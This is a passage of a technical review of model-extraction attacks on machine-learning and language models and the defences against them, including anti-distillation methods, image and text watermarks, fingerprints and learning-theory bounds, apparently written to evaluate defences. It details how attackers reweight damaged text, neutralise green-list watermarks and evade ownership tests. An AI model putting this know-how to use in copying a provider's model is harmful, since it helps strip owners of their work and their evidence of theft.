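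### DOGe: retraining the output layer

DOGe, short for Defensive Output Generation, builds the damage into the target itself. Li and colleagues retrain only the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{target}} \,\Vert\, P_{\text{proxy},i}\big).$$

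The first part keeps the target accurate. The second rewards it for giving probabilities unlike those of $N$ proxy students, and applies only to the reasoning, not the final answer. (The paper has a plus sign before $\lambda$, although its stated aim is to maximise the divergence.) Training takes 100 steps, and the defended model takes no more compute to run than the original.

After defensive training on GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter target gained 1.5 percentage points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, and lost 2.4 and 0.1 on two tests of commonsense reasoning. Across the same four tests, copies based on Llama-3.2-1B lost 9.0 to 20.8 points and copies based on Gemma-3-1b lost 20.4 to 39.0. The baseline for the copies' losses is unclear. In the text, it is a copy trained on the undefended target, but in a figure caption it is the attacker's model before any copying. If the caption is right, the attacker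 ended up with a worse model than they started with and would discard it.

The protection also depends on $\lambda$. At a third of the default value it was modest, and at about three times the default the performance of both the target and the copy fell to near zero. Li and colleagues found that the defended reasoning typically contained more expressions of doubt and redundant checks. In a case they call rare, the reasoning mixed languages and made no sense, though the answer was correct.

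### Trace rewriting

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, leave the target model unchanged and have a second language model rewrite its reasoning before the customer sees it. They instruct the second model to make the text bad to train on while keeping the answer and the general meaning. Another model proposes new wordings of this instruction, and Ma and colleagues score each one by training proxy student models on the rewritten text and measuring how much accuracy they lose. The model then uses the scores to propose better wordings.

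With the best instruction, copies stayed below 20% accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, a reduction of up to 61.3%. The target's own accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. A company protecting its best model probably wouldn't see that gain. The rewriter in the experiment, gpt-oss-120b, was many times larger than the 7-billion-parameter target and corrected its mistakes, but a leading company may have no stronger model to use. It would also have to pay for generating each answer twice. Allouah and colleagues report that rewriting can considerably reduce the quality of the reasoning, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

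### Deleting or reweighting damaged text

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defence configurations using the same procedure, but only against an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the responses as received. Liu and colleagues ran six extraction attacks against all three methods, but aimed their rewriting attacks at ownership signals.

An attacker's simplest precaution is to delete obviously damaged text. Libon and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment on antidistillation sampling with the original models and 5,231 prompts, each sent once. They removed repetitive passages before training, which took no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. This significantly raised the copy's accuracy at every defence strength that left the target with at least 70% accuracy. They also distinguish the query budget from the number of distinct prompts an attacker has, because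 an attacker with spare queries can resend a prompt that got a wrong answer.

The reweighting attack by Allouah and colleagues, introduced earlier, is more precise. The attacker estimates how much each text $y$, written in answer to prompt $x$, would help the model being trained, whose parameters are $\theta$:

$$v(x, y) = -\big\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta),\; \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x; \theta) \big\rangle, \qquad \text{weight} \propto e^{\eta\, v(x, y)}.$$

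Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a separate set of problems with known solutions, and $\eta$ sets how selective the attacker is. Apart from the sign, $v$ is the same measure of harm that antidistillation sampling uses, applied to a whole text instead of a single token. The attacker can compute it on the real student, while the provider had to estimate it on a proxy. At the paper's setting of $\eta = 0.5$, if a batch held two texts with values of 2 and −2, they would get 88% and 12% of the weight.

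The table shows results for antidistillation sampling and for Allouah and colleagues' own defence, Product-of-Experts, which mixes the target's token probabilities with a proxy student's. This favours tokens that are likely under both models.

| Problems | Defence | Target's accuracy | Copy, all texts weighted equally | Copy, texts reweighted | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
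| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the copy's accuracy by 23 points when the attacker weighted all the training text equally, but by only 5 when the attacker reweighted it. It also lowered the target's accuracy by 5 points, so the provider lost as much as the reweighting attacker. Product-of-Experts did slightly better, lowering the copy's accuracy by 7 points and the target's by 6. The results on MATH vary more between training runs, but the pattern is similar. Simple filtering also helped the attacker, though much less than reweighting did.

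Reweighting works because the defence damages some texts more than others. A provider could respond by damaging every text slightly, which would leave no clean texts to prefer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) takes a similar approach, changing only short, influential parts of the reasoning and designing the changes to be hard to detect. That should help against deletion, but an attacker who measures a text's effect on the student model doesn't need to spot the changes.

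### Rewriting the text or adding other data

Ma and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on their own defence. In one, the attacker ran the collected reasoning through Parrot, a paraphrasing tool from 2021. In the other, the attacker used an existing training method that gives more weight to the most informative steps. Both attacks produced a worse copy than ordinary training on the same text did.

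These failures are weak evidence that the defence is robust. Ma and colleagues explain that paraphrasing tends to destroy the structure of the reasoning, so the first attack damaged the text further. An attacker who noticed this would stop paraphrasing or use a better tool. A current language model could check each step against the final answer and correct it, but the experiments didn't include such an attacker. Giving more weight to steps that look informative could also backfire if the rewriter had changed those steps most. The attack by Allouah and colleagues instead weights texts by their measured effect on the student.

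None of these experiments includes an attacker who mixes damaged text with clean data. Ma and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker copies from a single model, but an attacker could add human-written solutions, text from an undefended open model or answers from a second provider. Mixing would probably dilute the damage, but it would also reduce what the copy gains from the target. A fair test would compare a model trained on the mixture with one trained on the clean data alone, to see whether the stolen text still adds anything.

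### Reinforcement learning after copying

An attacker can also train the copy further, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The copy attempts each problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier studies measured copies before this training, although developers commonly use it as the next step. In their experiments on several model families, copying followed by reinforcement learning gave more accurate models than either method alone.

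The explanation lies in what an ordinary accuracy score misses. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost always fail a test that allows one attempt, but has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning can build on those rare successes. Javaheri and colleagues found that copying widens the range of problems a model can solve occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably. Training on damaged text may lower the copy's accuracy score but still give it much of that wider range.

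Javaheri and colleagues tested this on antidistillation sampling, with a target of 1.5 billion parameters and a student of 0.5 billion. They ran the defence at three strengths, which reduced the target's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. The defence made the students worse immediately after copying, but after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings performed almost as well as one trained on undamaged text. They also did better than a student that had only reinforcement learning, so the damaged text had still taught them something useful. The loss persisted only at the strongest setting, where the target was hardly usable. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

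The experiment on this defence used one very small Qwen student model, and the paper warns that reinforcement-learning results from some Qwen models don't generalise. It covered only mathematics, where a program can check the answers. An attacker copying a model's legal advice or prose style has no such check. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing, so the defence may still make copying more expensive. The study didn't test DOGe or trace rewriting, and Ma and colleagues leave training methods other than ordinary supervised learning to future work.

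### Guessing the attacker's model

All three methods use proxy students to decide what counts as harmful text. The provider has to choose the proxies before releasing anything, while the attacker can choose the real student after seeing the text. Li and colleagues describe this as a game in which the provider moves first, but they then replace the attacker's choice with a fixed set of proxies. A provider needs to know whether text that is hard for the proxies to learn from is also hard for other students, but their theorem that copies will perform badly assumes that it is.

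Some evidence supports the assumption. Antidistillation sampling harmed a Llama model even though the proxy was a Qwen model. DOGe's proxies were also Qwen models, and it harmed Llama and Gemma students. Adding a second proxy changed DOGe's results by less than 1%, but both proxies were Qwen3 models, so this is little evidence about a more varied set. The final students in those tests had about 1 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones remain untested. For trace rewriting, Ma and colleagues found that more capable students lost more accuracy, which suggests that an attacker wouldn't necessarily avoid the harm by using a stronger model.

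However, the researchers picked these students in advance, whereas an attacker can train several and keep the best. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of models available to the attacker and $R$ is the released text, the relevant figure is

$$\max_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \; \text{Accuracy}(S \text{ trained on } R).$$

As with untried attacks, a result for one student is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Trying more students takes computing time but no more queries, so the provider can't notice or limit the search. The provider can update its defence for future answers, but the attacker keeps the answers already collected and can use them to train open models released after the provider chose its proxies.

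### Withholding the reasoning

Commercial providers often hide the full reasoning and return only the answer, sometimes with a summary. Withholding can be much more effective than damaging the text. On GSM8K, training on answers alone gave a copy with 3.4% accuracy, compared with about 50% for copies made by the attackers who reweighted damaged reasoning. But customers can no longer check how the model reached its answer, and Allouah and colleagues found that copies still learned from summaries. For some requests, the provider can't withhold the steps. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof. Leaving out steps would harm the researcher as much as an attacker who sent the same request.

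## Proving that a model was stolen, and attackers who erase the proof

Providers who cannot prevent copying can still use an ownership test, which checks a suspect model for a watermark or fingerprint and flags the model if that trait is strong enough to pass a threshold. The attacker then needs a useful copy in which the trait stays below the threshold.

Attackers can try to remove the trait that identifies a stolen model privately, without sending more queries. They can rewrite the answers before training the copy on them, choose a training method that tends to lose the trait, or correct the copy's outputs once it is running. But most tests depend on a secret key, and without it attackers cannot run the test to check how much of the trait is left.

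### Watermarks for image classifiers

Adi and colleagues published a well-known design called the trigger set in 2018. The owner gives each picture in a set of abstract pictures a random wrong label, then trains the model to return those labels alongside its normal task. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the pictures and counts the matches. With 100 pictures and ten classes, an independent model would match about ten labels by chance, while a stolen model file would match nearly all.

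This watermark may not survive extraction, because the thief trains a new model. A thief who queries the target with photographs of animals never sends the abstract pictures, and the answers about animals contain little trace of the odd labels. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) therefore puts the watermark in the answers themselves. It returns a wrong class for a small share $r$ of queries, typically under 0.5%. A copy trained on the answers also learns these errors, and the affected inputs become the trigger set.

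As in the keyed-noise scheme described earlier, a hash of the input and a secret key decides which answers are wrong, so repeating a query reveals nothing. The system reads the first 128 bits of the hash for input $x$ as a number $h(x)$ and returns a wrong answer when

$$h(x) < r \cdot 2^{128}.$$

The other 128 bits determine how the confidence scores are shuffled. At $r = 0.5\%$, a customer who sends 50,000 images gets about 250 wrong answers. Because each customer sends different inputs, the trigger set also identifies the account used to steal the model. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports that copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier reproduced 92% of the planted labels and had 79% accuracy on ordinary images.

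Szyller and colleagues assume that the thief offers the copy to the public and treats every answer from the original model as correct. An attacker who knows the defence has no reason to trust them all.

Jia and colleagues introduced another approach, called entangled watermarks. The owner adds a small pattern to images of one class and trains the model to assign them to a similar class. An extra term in the loss pushes the network to represent the altered and ordinary images similarly. A copy that learns the ordinary classes should also learn the response to the pattern, even if the thief never sends an image that contains it.

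Dataset inference tests whether a model was stolen without relying on a planted signal. A classifier is usually more confident about examples from its training data than about new ones, and a copy trained on its answers tends to inherit some of this difference. The owner compares the suspect's behaviour on private training examples with its behaviour on new examples of the same kind. A clear gap suggests that the suspect learned from the owner's data, directly or through the target. However, Asokan notes in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* that under some conditions the method misses stolen models or flags ones that were not stolen.

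### Removing image watermarks

In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven image watermarks against many removal attacks. Their attacker knew which scheme the owner had chosen but not its settings. An attack succeeded if the copy's watermark score fell below the threshold and its accuracy was no more than five percentage points below the target's. The original papers gave no method for setting a threshold, so Lukas and colleagues measured the scores of independent models and chose a level that only about 5% of them would reach by chance.

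None of the eleven watermarks survived every attack. The table shows how three of them fared against attackers who only had query access.

| Watermark | Copy trained from scratch | Copy built on a pre-trained model | Copy trained on averaged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set (Adi) | Removed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Removed on both | Not tested |
| Entangled (Jia) | Survived on both | Removed on both | Not tested |
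| DAWN | Survived on CIFAR-10, removed on ImageNet | Survived on CIFAR-10, removed on ImageNet | Removed on both |

The trigger set disappeared under ordinary extraction, as expected. The entangled watermark survived when the attacker trained the copy from scratch, but not when the attacker used transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other images. Lukas and colleagues suggest that this watermark is stored in simple visual features, which a pre-trained model already has and so does not relearn.

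The averaging attack, designed specifically for DAWN, works like the smoothing attack described earlier and does not require the attacker to learn the key. If one version of an image gets a planted wrong label, the others will probably get the right one. DAWN tries to recognise similar images and give them the same answer, but this did not stop the attack.

Transfer learning followed by label smoothing, which spreads a little probability over all classes during training, removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets. So an attacker could use this combination without knowing which scheme the owner chose. Lukas and colleagues also state that transfer learning alone removes every watermark on CIFAR-10, but their results table shows that DAWN survived it.

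In the extraction experiments, these attackers could use all the images in the target's training set, labelled by the target. Transfer learning needed only about 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, but a successful attack on ImageNet took at least 500,000. Attackers with only unrelated pictures generally failed, because their CIFAR-10 copies kept almost all of the watermarks and their ImageNet copies were too inaccurate. Computing costs were a minor obstacle, since transfer learning on ImageNet cost about $10, compared with $43 for training a model from scratch.

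### Text watermarks that a copy inherits

Many text watermarks were made to identify machine-written text, and researchers later found that they can also expose copies. In a common design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key and the last few tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each new token. The model then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly. If the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, and a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ green ones, the detector computes

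$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A text with 80 gives $z = 4.9$, and a score at least that high occurs by chance in fewer than one in a million ordinary texts. This probability is called the p-value, and a smaller p-value is stronger evidence.

A model trained on watermarked text also learns to favour the green tokens, though more weakly. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this inheritance radioactivity. The provider needs a lot of the copy's text to detect it. If a copy picks green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%, $z$ is only 0.7 after 1,000 tokens but 7.3 after 100,000.

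Another problem with large samples is that a model may repeat one phrase thousands of times, or echo watermarked words from the prompt, and the detector would then count the same evidence repeatedly. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once, and skip combinations that already appeared in the prompt. Without these steps, their p-values were unreliable.

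They trained Llama-7B on about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, varying the share of watermarked text from none to all. When the provider could see the copy's token probabilities, a share of 5% was enough for a p-value below $10^{-5}$, even without records of what the thief had received. If the provider had kept records and the thief had used a tenth of the text in them, the p-value fell below $10^{-30}$.

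### Attackers who expect a text watermark

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker who expects such a watermark can keep the stolen knowledge and erase the evidence. They trained two small Llama models on 200,000 questions and answers from a watermarked GLM-4-9b-chat. They tested both the green-list design and SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbots.

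Their attacker assumes that the watermark depends on a few preceding tokens but knows neither the scheme nor the key. The attacker works out the favoured tokens by comparing the student model before and after training. For each short prefix $p$, such as the word "the", the attacker averages the two models' predictions over many passages that end in $p$. Each possible next token $v$ then gets a score:

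$$d(v \mid p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\left(2,\; \frac{P_{\text{after}}(v \mid p)}{P_{\text{before}}(v \mid p)}\right) \text{ if its probability rose, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If training raised a token's probability from 2% to 3%, its score is 0.75. Averaging across passages largely cancels out what the student learned about a subject, because that knowledge changes its predictions differently from passage to passage. The watermark remains because it favours the same tokens after "the" every time.

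The attacker can use these scores in two ways. In targeted paraphrasing, another model rewrites the training data while avoiding high-scoring tokens, and the attacker trains a new copy on the result. In neutralisation, the attacker keeps the first copy and makes those tokens less likely whenever the copy generates text. The table compares both with ordinary paraphrasing for Llama-7B and a green list that depends on one preceding token. MT-Bench tests writing, reasoning and conversation, and is scored out of 10.

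| Model | p-value, 10,000 tokens | p-value, 30,000 tokens | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before copying | – | – | 2.64 |
| Copy, no removal | $4 \times 10^{-28}$ | $8 \times 10^{-79}$ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 0.002 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3.40 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.69 | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Neutralisation | 0.099 | 0.012 | 4.02 |

Targeted paraphrasing removed the watermark but also about three-quarters of the student's gain from copying. With one SynthID-Text setting, the student scored lower than before it copied anything. Neutralisation kept the whole gain, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it removes the watermark thoroughly.

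But in their own figures, the p-value under neutralisation still falls steadily as the sample grows, from 0.099 at 10,000 tokens to 0.034 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000. An unwatermarked model shows no comparable fall, so part of the signal probably remains. If $z$ kept growing with the square root of the sample, 300,000 tokens would give a p-value far below one in a million. Pan and colleagues scored a million tokens in other settings, so a provider could plausibly collect that many. Neutralisation also leaves the copy's parameters unchanged, so if the thief publishes them, the provider can run the copy without the correction.

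Making the watermark's rule more complicated does not easily solve the provider's problem, because a green list that depends on more preceding tokens is harder for an attacker to work out but also harder for a student model to learn. When Pan and colleagues used three preceding tokens, a million tokens from the student gave a p-value of 0.14, even without a removal attack.

Some attackers may lose the watermark just by copying from several providers. In an artificial case where two targets used exactly opposite green lists, training on an equal mix of their outputs raised the p-value from about $10^{-28}$ to 0.28. The evidence also weakened when one target used a green list and the other used SynthID-Text, with p-values of $6 \times 10^{-9}$ for one and 0.003 for the other. Adding more targets with random keys weakened it further, while the copy's performance stayed about the same.

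### The October 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers six extraction attacks, ten defences and two rewriting attacks. To compare the extraction attacks, they used each one to copy Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 queries. Four of the attacks took their queries from a shared pool of 100,000 prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. Model Leeching put prompts from the pool into templates, and QEDKS generated its own.

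| Attack | How it trains the copy | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Directly on the target's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | On the short answer parsed from each response | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| LoRD | On comparisons between the target's answers and the copy's attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| SODA | To prefer the target's answers over those of an earlier copy | 61.12% | 0.338 |
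| GAD | Against a second model that learns to tell the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |
| QEDKS | On answers to templates and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |

The accuracy figures probably reflect the starting model more than the theft, because SeqKD's copy did about as well with 100 queries (60.70%) as with 10,000 (60.54%).

The ten defences are three query detectors, three anti-distillation methods, three signals that a copy should inherit, and a fingerprint called DuFFin. Liu and colleagues tested them on a different pair of models, copying Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct into Qwen2.5-7B, and used at most three of the extraction attacks (SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA).

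The inherited signals are antidistillation fingerprinting (ADFP); GINSEW, which hides a periodic pattern in the model's word choices; and a green-list watermark with the radioactivity test. None reliably separated copies of the protected target from copies of the unprotected one. With SeqKD, the radioactivity test gave a p-value of 0.324 with the watermark and 0.355 without it. With QEDKS, it gave about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ with the watermark and $2.6 \times 10^{-8}$ without it. The last p-value is a false alarm, since it would normally be overwhelming evidence of a watermark and the target had none.

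The benchmark's settings may explain why the green-list signal was so weak. Its watermark used a longer context than the one Sander and colleagues tested, and its copies trained on only 1,000 answers. Pan and colleagues used 200,000 and still lost the signal at a similar context length. The result is therefore poor evidence against text watermarks in general.

DuFFin tests a suspect model with multiple-choice questions and measures how often its answers agree with the target's. The three copies agreed with the target on 25% to 47% of 508 questions, but four models that had not been extracted from it agreed on 28% to 71%. When a copy was compared with one of these models at random, the copy had the higher score only one time in six. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family as the target, scored highest. Two of the copies scored lower than the model they started from, so extraction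 apparently transferred little of the behaviour that the questions measure.

### Testing the copy after rewriting

The rewriting attacks again use the Llama models. The attacker paraphrases the answers with a model called DIPPER, or translates them into French and back, then trains a new copy on the rewritten answers with SeqKD. Liu and colleagues ran the ownership test on this copy and also measured its accuracy and fidelity. Testing only the rewritten text would not have been enough, because rewriting can remove useful content along with the watermark, and a low detector score helps a thief only if the copy is still useful.

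| Signal | Training text | Detector score | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADFP | As received | 0 | 60.29% | 0.325 |
| ADFP | Paraphrased | 0 | 56.67% | 0.140 |
| ADFP | Translated and back | 0 | 48.86% | 0.035 |
| GINSEW | As received | $4.3 \times 10^{-22}$ | 56.31% | 0.376 |
| GINSEW | Paraphrased | $4.4 \times 10^{-21}$ | 56.17% | 0.167 |
| GINSEW | Translated and back | $7.8 \times 10^{-23}$ | 51.11% | 0.047 |
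| Radioactivity | As received | p = 0.309 | 58.05% | 0.377 |
| Radioactivity | Paraphrased | p = 0.528 | 56.05% | 0.173 |
| Radioactivity | Translated and back | p = 0.797 | 48.62% | 0.088 |

Higher ADFP and GINSEW scores are stronger evidence of theft, as are lower p-values for radioactivity. A copy trained on unprotected answers had 58.29% accuracy and a fidelity of 0.374. It scored 0 on ADFP and $5.1 \times 10^{-21}$ on GINSEW, and its p-value for radioactivity was 0.901.

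The attackers had no clear proof to erase. ADFP left no signal in the copy, and the GINSEW score was lower with protection than without. The radioactivity p-value rose after rewriting, but it started at 0.309, and an innocent model would get a p-value that low almost a third of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore say that rewriting counts as evasion only if the defence first raised the score above that of an unprotected copy.

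The experiment gives better evidence about how much rewriting reduces the copies' performance. Translation lowered their accuracy by between 5 and 11 percentage points. Paraphrasing lowered it by at most 4 points but more than halved their fidelity, a loss that a thief who only wants correct answers might accept.

This attacker is far from the worst case, because they lack the keys, rules and thresholds and apply one fixed rewriting tool without looking for the favoured tokens. The attacker in the experiments by Pan and colleagues also has no key, but learns enough of the rules to target them. An attacker who knew everything could run the provider's test on each new copy and keep adjusting the copy until the test no longer identified it as stolen.

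### Owners who accuse innocent models

A provider could catch more altered copies by lowering the threshold, but would also flag more innocent models. If the trigger set has 100 pictures with random labels and the model has ten classes, an independent model has about a 4% chance of matching 16 or more labels. A provider who used that threshold on 1,000 independent models would wrongly flag about 40 of them. Requiring 28 matches reduces the chance to less than one in a million, but a thief can then escape detection by weakening the watermark to 27 matches, without removing it completely.

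Some watermarks also make honest developers look guilty. Frontier stitching, one of the eleven that Lukas and colleagues tested, uses adversarial examples that the owner has trained the model to classify correctly. An independently developed model trained to resist adversarial examples may also classify many of them correctly. On ImageNet, Lukas and colleagues had to set the threshold for identifying a stolen model at about 72% of the examples classified correctly to keep false alarms at about 5%.

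The calculation for random labels also assumes an honest owner. Asokan describes how a dishonest owner can frame a competitor. The accuser alters pictures so that most models misclassify them in the same way, then registers the pictures and wrong labels as a watermark, without training a model on odd labels. The usual safeguard is a timestamp showing that the owner registered the watermark before the dispute. This stops people from inventing a watermark after seeing a competitor's answers, but the altered pictures can fool even models that did not exist when the accuser registered the watermark.

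Suppose an innocent model gives the accuser's label for 40% of such pictures. The accuser would get about 40 matches out of 100, well above the threshold of 28. A judge might have to require 60 matches to protect innocent developers, and a real thief could then keep more than half of the watermark without being caught.

The judge could prevent false claims by creating every watermark, but Asokan expects that to become a bottleneck. Checking how each owner made their watermark would take a lot of resources. Developers could also train their models to resist the altered pictures, but honest developers would then have to give up some accuracy to protect themselves against false claims.

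## What theory says a defence can achieve against an informed attacker

A provider that gives honest customers good answers must also give them to an attacker whose queries look honest. A detector cannot flag these queries, and worse answers would hurt customers as much as the attacker. The conclusion that nobody can prevent extraction depends on three premises. The attacker's queries must be indistinguishable from honest ones, the answers must be enough to train a good copy, and the attacker must be able to send as many queries as the copy needs.

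When all three hold, learning theory gives an estimate of the cost. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, recall a standard bound for someone who learns from randomly drawn examples. Suppose that the attacker's queries follow the honest distribution and that the defence answers a share $\nu$ of them wrongly. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the attacker needs about

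$$\frac{\nu + \varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2}\, d$$

queries to find a model that disagrees with the answers on at most a share $\nu + \varepsilon$ of inputs. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible way. The target itself disagrees with the altered answers on a share $\nu$, so copy and target disagree on at most $2\nu + \varepsilon$.

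With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and no wrong answers, the formula gives $100d$ queries. If the provider answers 2% of queries wrongly, the formula gives $300d$, and the copy still agrees with the target on at least 95% of inputs. However, the bound ignores computing time. For large neural networks, $d$ can also be in the millions, which makes the estimate far higher than the number of queries attackers have needed in experiments.

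### Where the argument breaks down

Attackers who know little about a provider's customers cannot imitate them well. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes a defence for decision trees, models that classify an input through a series of questions about its features. The defence monitors what share of a user's queries fall close to the tree's decision boundaries. An attacker can keep that share low by sending cover queries elsewhere, but must know roughly where the boundaries are. Attackers who knew 10% of the data could not extract the whole tree even with 40 cover queries for every extraction query, while those who knew more had a better chance.

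An attacker who sends only honest-looking queries may also learn too little to copy the model. If a provider hides its language model's reasoning from all users, the attacker sees only final answers, however ordinary the prompts look. Customers may rarely send the unusual inputs on which the attacker most needs the copy to match the target. For some models, learning from random examples appears to require an infeasible amount of computation, even when the examples contain enough information to copy the model.

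The provider can also limit query volume through prices, quotas or puzzles. These limits apply to customers too, and an attacker with many accounts can get around per-account limits.

Even where the argument works, it can support claims of different strength. If theft is impossible to prevent, the attacker gets a good copy unless the provider ruins the service. If theft is impossible to detect, the provider cannot tell the attacker from a customer, but might still stop the theft by limiting everyone. If a defence only makes theft harder, a determined attacker still gets a copy, but needs more queries, accounts or computing time.

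### Extraction as active learning

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, and in the version called query synthesis it can make up any input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that a model-stealing attacker can do the same. Any query-synthesis algorithm that learns a type of model with $q$ queries is therefore also an extraction attack with $q$ queries, and progress in active learning can produce new attacks.

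A model might approve every applicant whose score is above a secret threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. The attacker first asks about a score of 0.5. If the model approves it, $t$ is lower, so the attacker asks about 0.25 next, and otherwise about 0.75. Each answer halves the range that could contain $t$, so ten answers narrow it to less than 1/1000. An attacker who sends random scores needs on the order of 1,000 queries for the same precision, because some must happen to fall close to $t$ on either side.

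A halfspace extends this to $d$ features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and returns only the sign of the total. To learn the weights with error $\varepsilon$, the number of queries grows roughly as

$$d \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for chosen inputs, but } \; \frac{d}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for random ones.}$$

In an experiment on digit images with 64 features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted the weights to within $10^{-4}$ using 900 queries, which would have cost nine US cents at Amazon's prices. The attacker saw only labels. With exact scores, 65 queries would have been enough.

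Other bounds of this kind cover decision trees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm from the 1990s that learns a tree using a number of queries polynomial in the tree's size and the number of features. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives algorithms that provably copy tree-based models with perfect fidelity, and bounds the number of queries they need. These results describe how much an attacker can learn from truthful answers.

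### Why random noise does not stop learning

Now suppose that the provider in the threshold example flips each answer with probability $\rho$, independently every time. A single wrong answer would send the search into the wrong half, so the attacker repeats each question $k$ times and follows the majority. The probability that the majority is wrong is at most

$$e^{-k(1-2\rho)^2/2},$$

which shrinks quickly as $k$ grows, provided that $\rho$ is below one half.

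Chandrasekaran and colleagues turn this into a general result for models with two classes. If an attack needs $q$ queries without noise and succeeds with probability $1-\delta$, then an attacker facing noise can succeed with probability $1 - 2\delta$ using

$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q \,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. The table applies the formula to the ten-step threshold search with $\delta = 0.01$. The figures are upper limits, and a more careful attacker would need fewer queries.

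| Share of answers flipped | Queries per step | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 86 | 860 |
| 30% | 345 | 3,450 |
| 40% | 1,380 | 13,800 |
| 45% | 5,530 | 55,300 |
| 49% | 138,000 | 1,380,000 |

Noise can force the attacker to make a very large number of queries, but only at levels that make the service almost worthless. If the service randomly flips 49% of its answers, a customer who asks once gets the right answer barely more often than by tossing a coin. At 50%, the answers give neither customers nor attackers any information.

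Better algorithms avoid the logarithmic factor. For halfspaces, the number of queries needed under noise grows roughly as

$$\frac{d}{(1-2\rho)^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

On the digit images, flipping 40% of the answers raised the attacker's total from 900 queries to 36,546, or from $0.09 to $3.65.

The majority-vote result assumes fresh noise for each query. If the provider fixes the noise for each input, the attacker has to vary the inputs slightly, as described earlier. Repeated or near-identical queries are easy to spot, so a provider could combine noise with a detector. The attacker would then have to go back to ordinary-looking queries and would need more of them, because they would be learning from random examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no straightforward way to extend their result to models that return a number instead of a class.

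### Noise concentrated near the boundary

The result also requires the right answer to be the more likely one for every input. A provider can break this condition near the decision boundary, where an active learner spends most of its queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence by Alabdulmohsin and others that learns a distribution of accurate halfspaces and draws a new one for each query. The halfspaces nearly all agree far from the boundary, so most customers notice little, but they disagree enough close to it that the answers become almost random. The best query-synthesis algorithms failed to recover the model.

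A passive learner, which spreads its queries over all inputs, succeeded. To see how this can work in the threshold example, suppose every answer within 0.05 of $t$ is a coin toss. Binary search gets stuck once it reaches that band. But if the attacker sends scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coin tosses on the two sides of $t$ balance out, and the share of approvals is still $1-t$. Estimating that share to within about 0.001 takes about 250,000 queries when $t$ is near the middle, compared with ten for binary search without the defence.

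The defence therefore removed the sometimes large advantage of choosing queries cleverly, but it did not prevent extraction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch", and that a provider may have to sacrifice accuracy to stop an attacker.

### Queries that no efficient detector can recognise

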